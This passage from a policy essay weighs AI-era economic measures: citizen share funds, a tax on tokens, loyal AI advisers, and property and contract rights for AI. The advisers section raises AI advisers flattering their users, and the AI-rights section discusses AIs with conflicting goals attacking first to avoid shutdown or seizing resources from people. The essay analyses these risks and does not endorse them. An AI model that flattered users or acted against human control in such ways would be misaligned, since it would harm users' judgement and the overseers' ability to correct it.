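| AI advisers loyal to each citizen | Small, unless a foreign supplier withdraws the model | Users may prefer flattery |
| Property and contract rights for AI | AIs could move their own wealth abroad | People's share of wealth may shrink |

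**Wide ownership.** *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares when they turn 18 and temporarily ban them from selling it. If AI then reduced the value of someone's work, higher dividends would make up for it. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes "social automation funds". A fund can own companies anywhere, so citizens would keep their income even if those companies left the country.

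Paying for the shares is the difficult part. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British government that taxes robots and digital services and keeps more computing power at home. Together these measures raise about 5.2% of output and rebuild the fund to more than three times output. If a fund of that size earned 4% a year, it would pay out 12% of output, most of the 15 points of tax revenue lost in the earlier example. But a government that controlled the fund could stop paying its critics. Shares in citizens' own names would be somewhat safer, though poor citizens might sell them as soon as the ban on selling ended.

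**Token taxes.** AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on that charge, collected where the customer is. At a rate of 10%, a dollar's worth of tokens would bring the government ten cents, even if the data centre were in a tax haven. Countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens, or charge a standard amount for that type of model if they could not.

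Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses from the token tax when they use AI to make other products, so as not to discourage investment. That makes sense economically, but a company that replaced all its accountants with AI might pay no token tax. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own chips, and nobody has a reliable way to detect this yet.

Retaliation may be a bigger threat than capital flight. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that several countries adopt a token tax together, so the tax would work better as a regional measure than a national one.

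A country that imports its AI would get little of the profit from it without taxing that profit or owning shares in the foreign companies that earn it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the profits of AI owners settle at about an eighth of output by default, and approach half if AI companies both gain more power over prices and take over more of the economy.

**Loyal advisers.** A government could require AI advisers to act in their users' interests, as many countries require of lawyers. Citizens could use them to understand a budget or challenge an official decision. The debate experiment suggests that each citizen should have two advisers that argue against each other, since one persuasive adviser is harder to check. But *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave good ratings to conversations that might have undermined their judgement, so companies competing for customers might build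 advisers that flatter them. A state-run adviser might avoid that but favour the government. The state would also need models it could run itself, because a foreign government could cut off access, as the US government did in June 2026.

**Legal rights for AI.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. They worry about AIs whose goals conflict with people's. If people can shut down such an AI at will, it has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to shut it down before it does. Enforceable contracts would let both sides gain from many small trades, which either would lose by attacking. An AI that owned property would also have an interest in courts that protect property, including people's.

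The proposal depends on AIs continuing to need those courts and having something to gain from people. If human work became worthless, people could still trade land, energy or permission to operate, but an AI strong enough to take these might do so instead of paying. AIs could also set up property law among themselves that left people out, much as European settlers protected one another's land titles while taking land from indigenous peoples.

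Salib and Goldstein's remedy also conflicts with Millidge's, because he wants to stop AIs from building up their own capital and property rights would let them do it. As a compromise, a government could let AIs own enough to make contracts worthwhile and tax anything above a limit. It would also have to keep property rights separate from the vote, because an AI could otherwise get a million votes by copying itself a million times.
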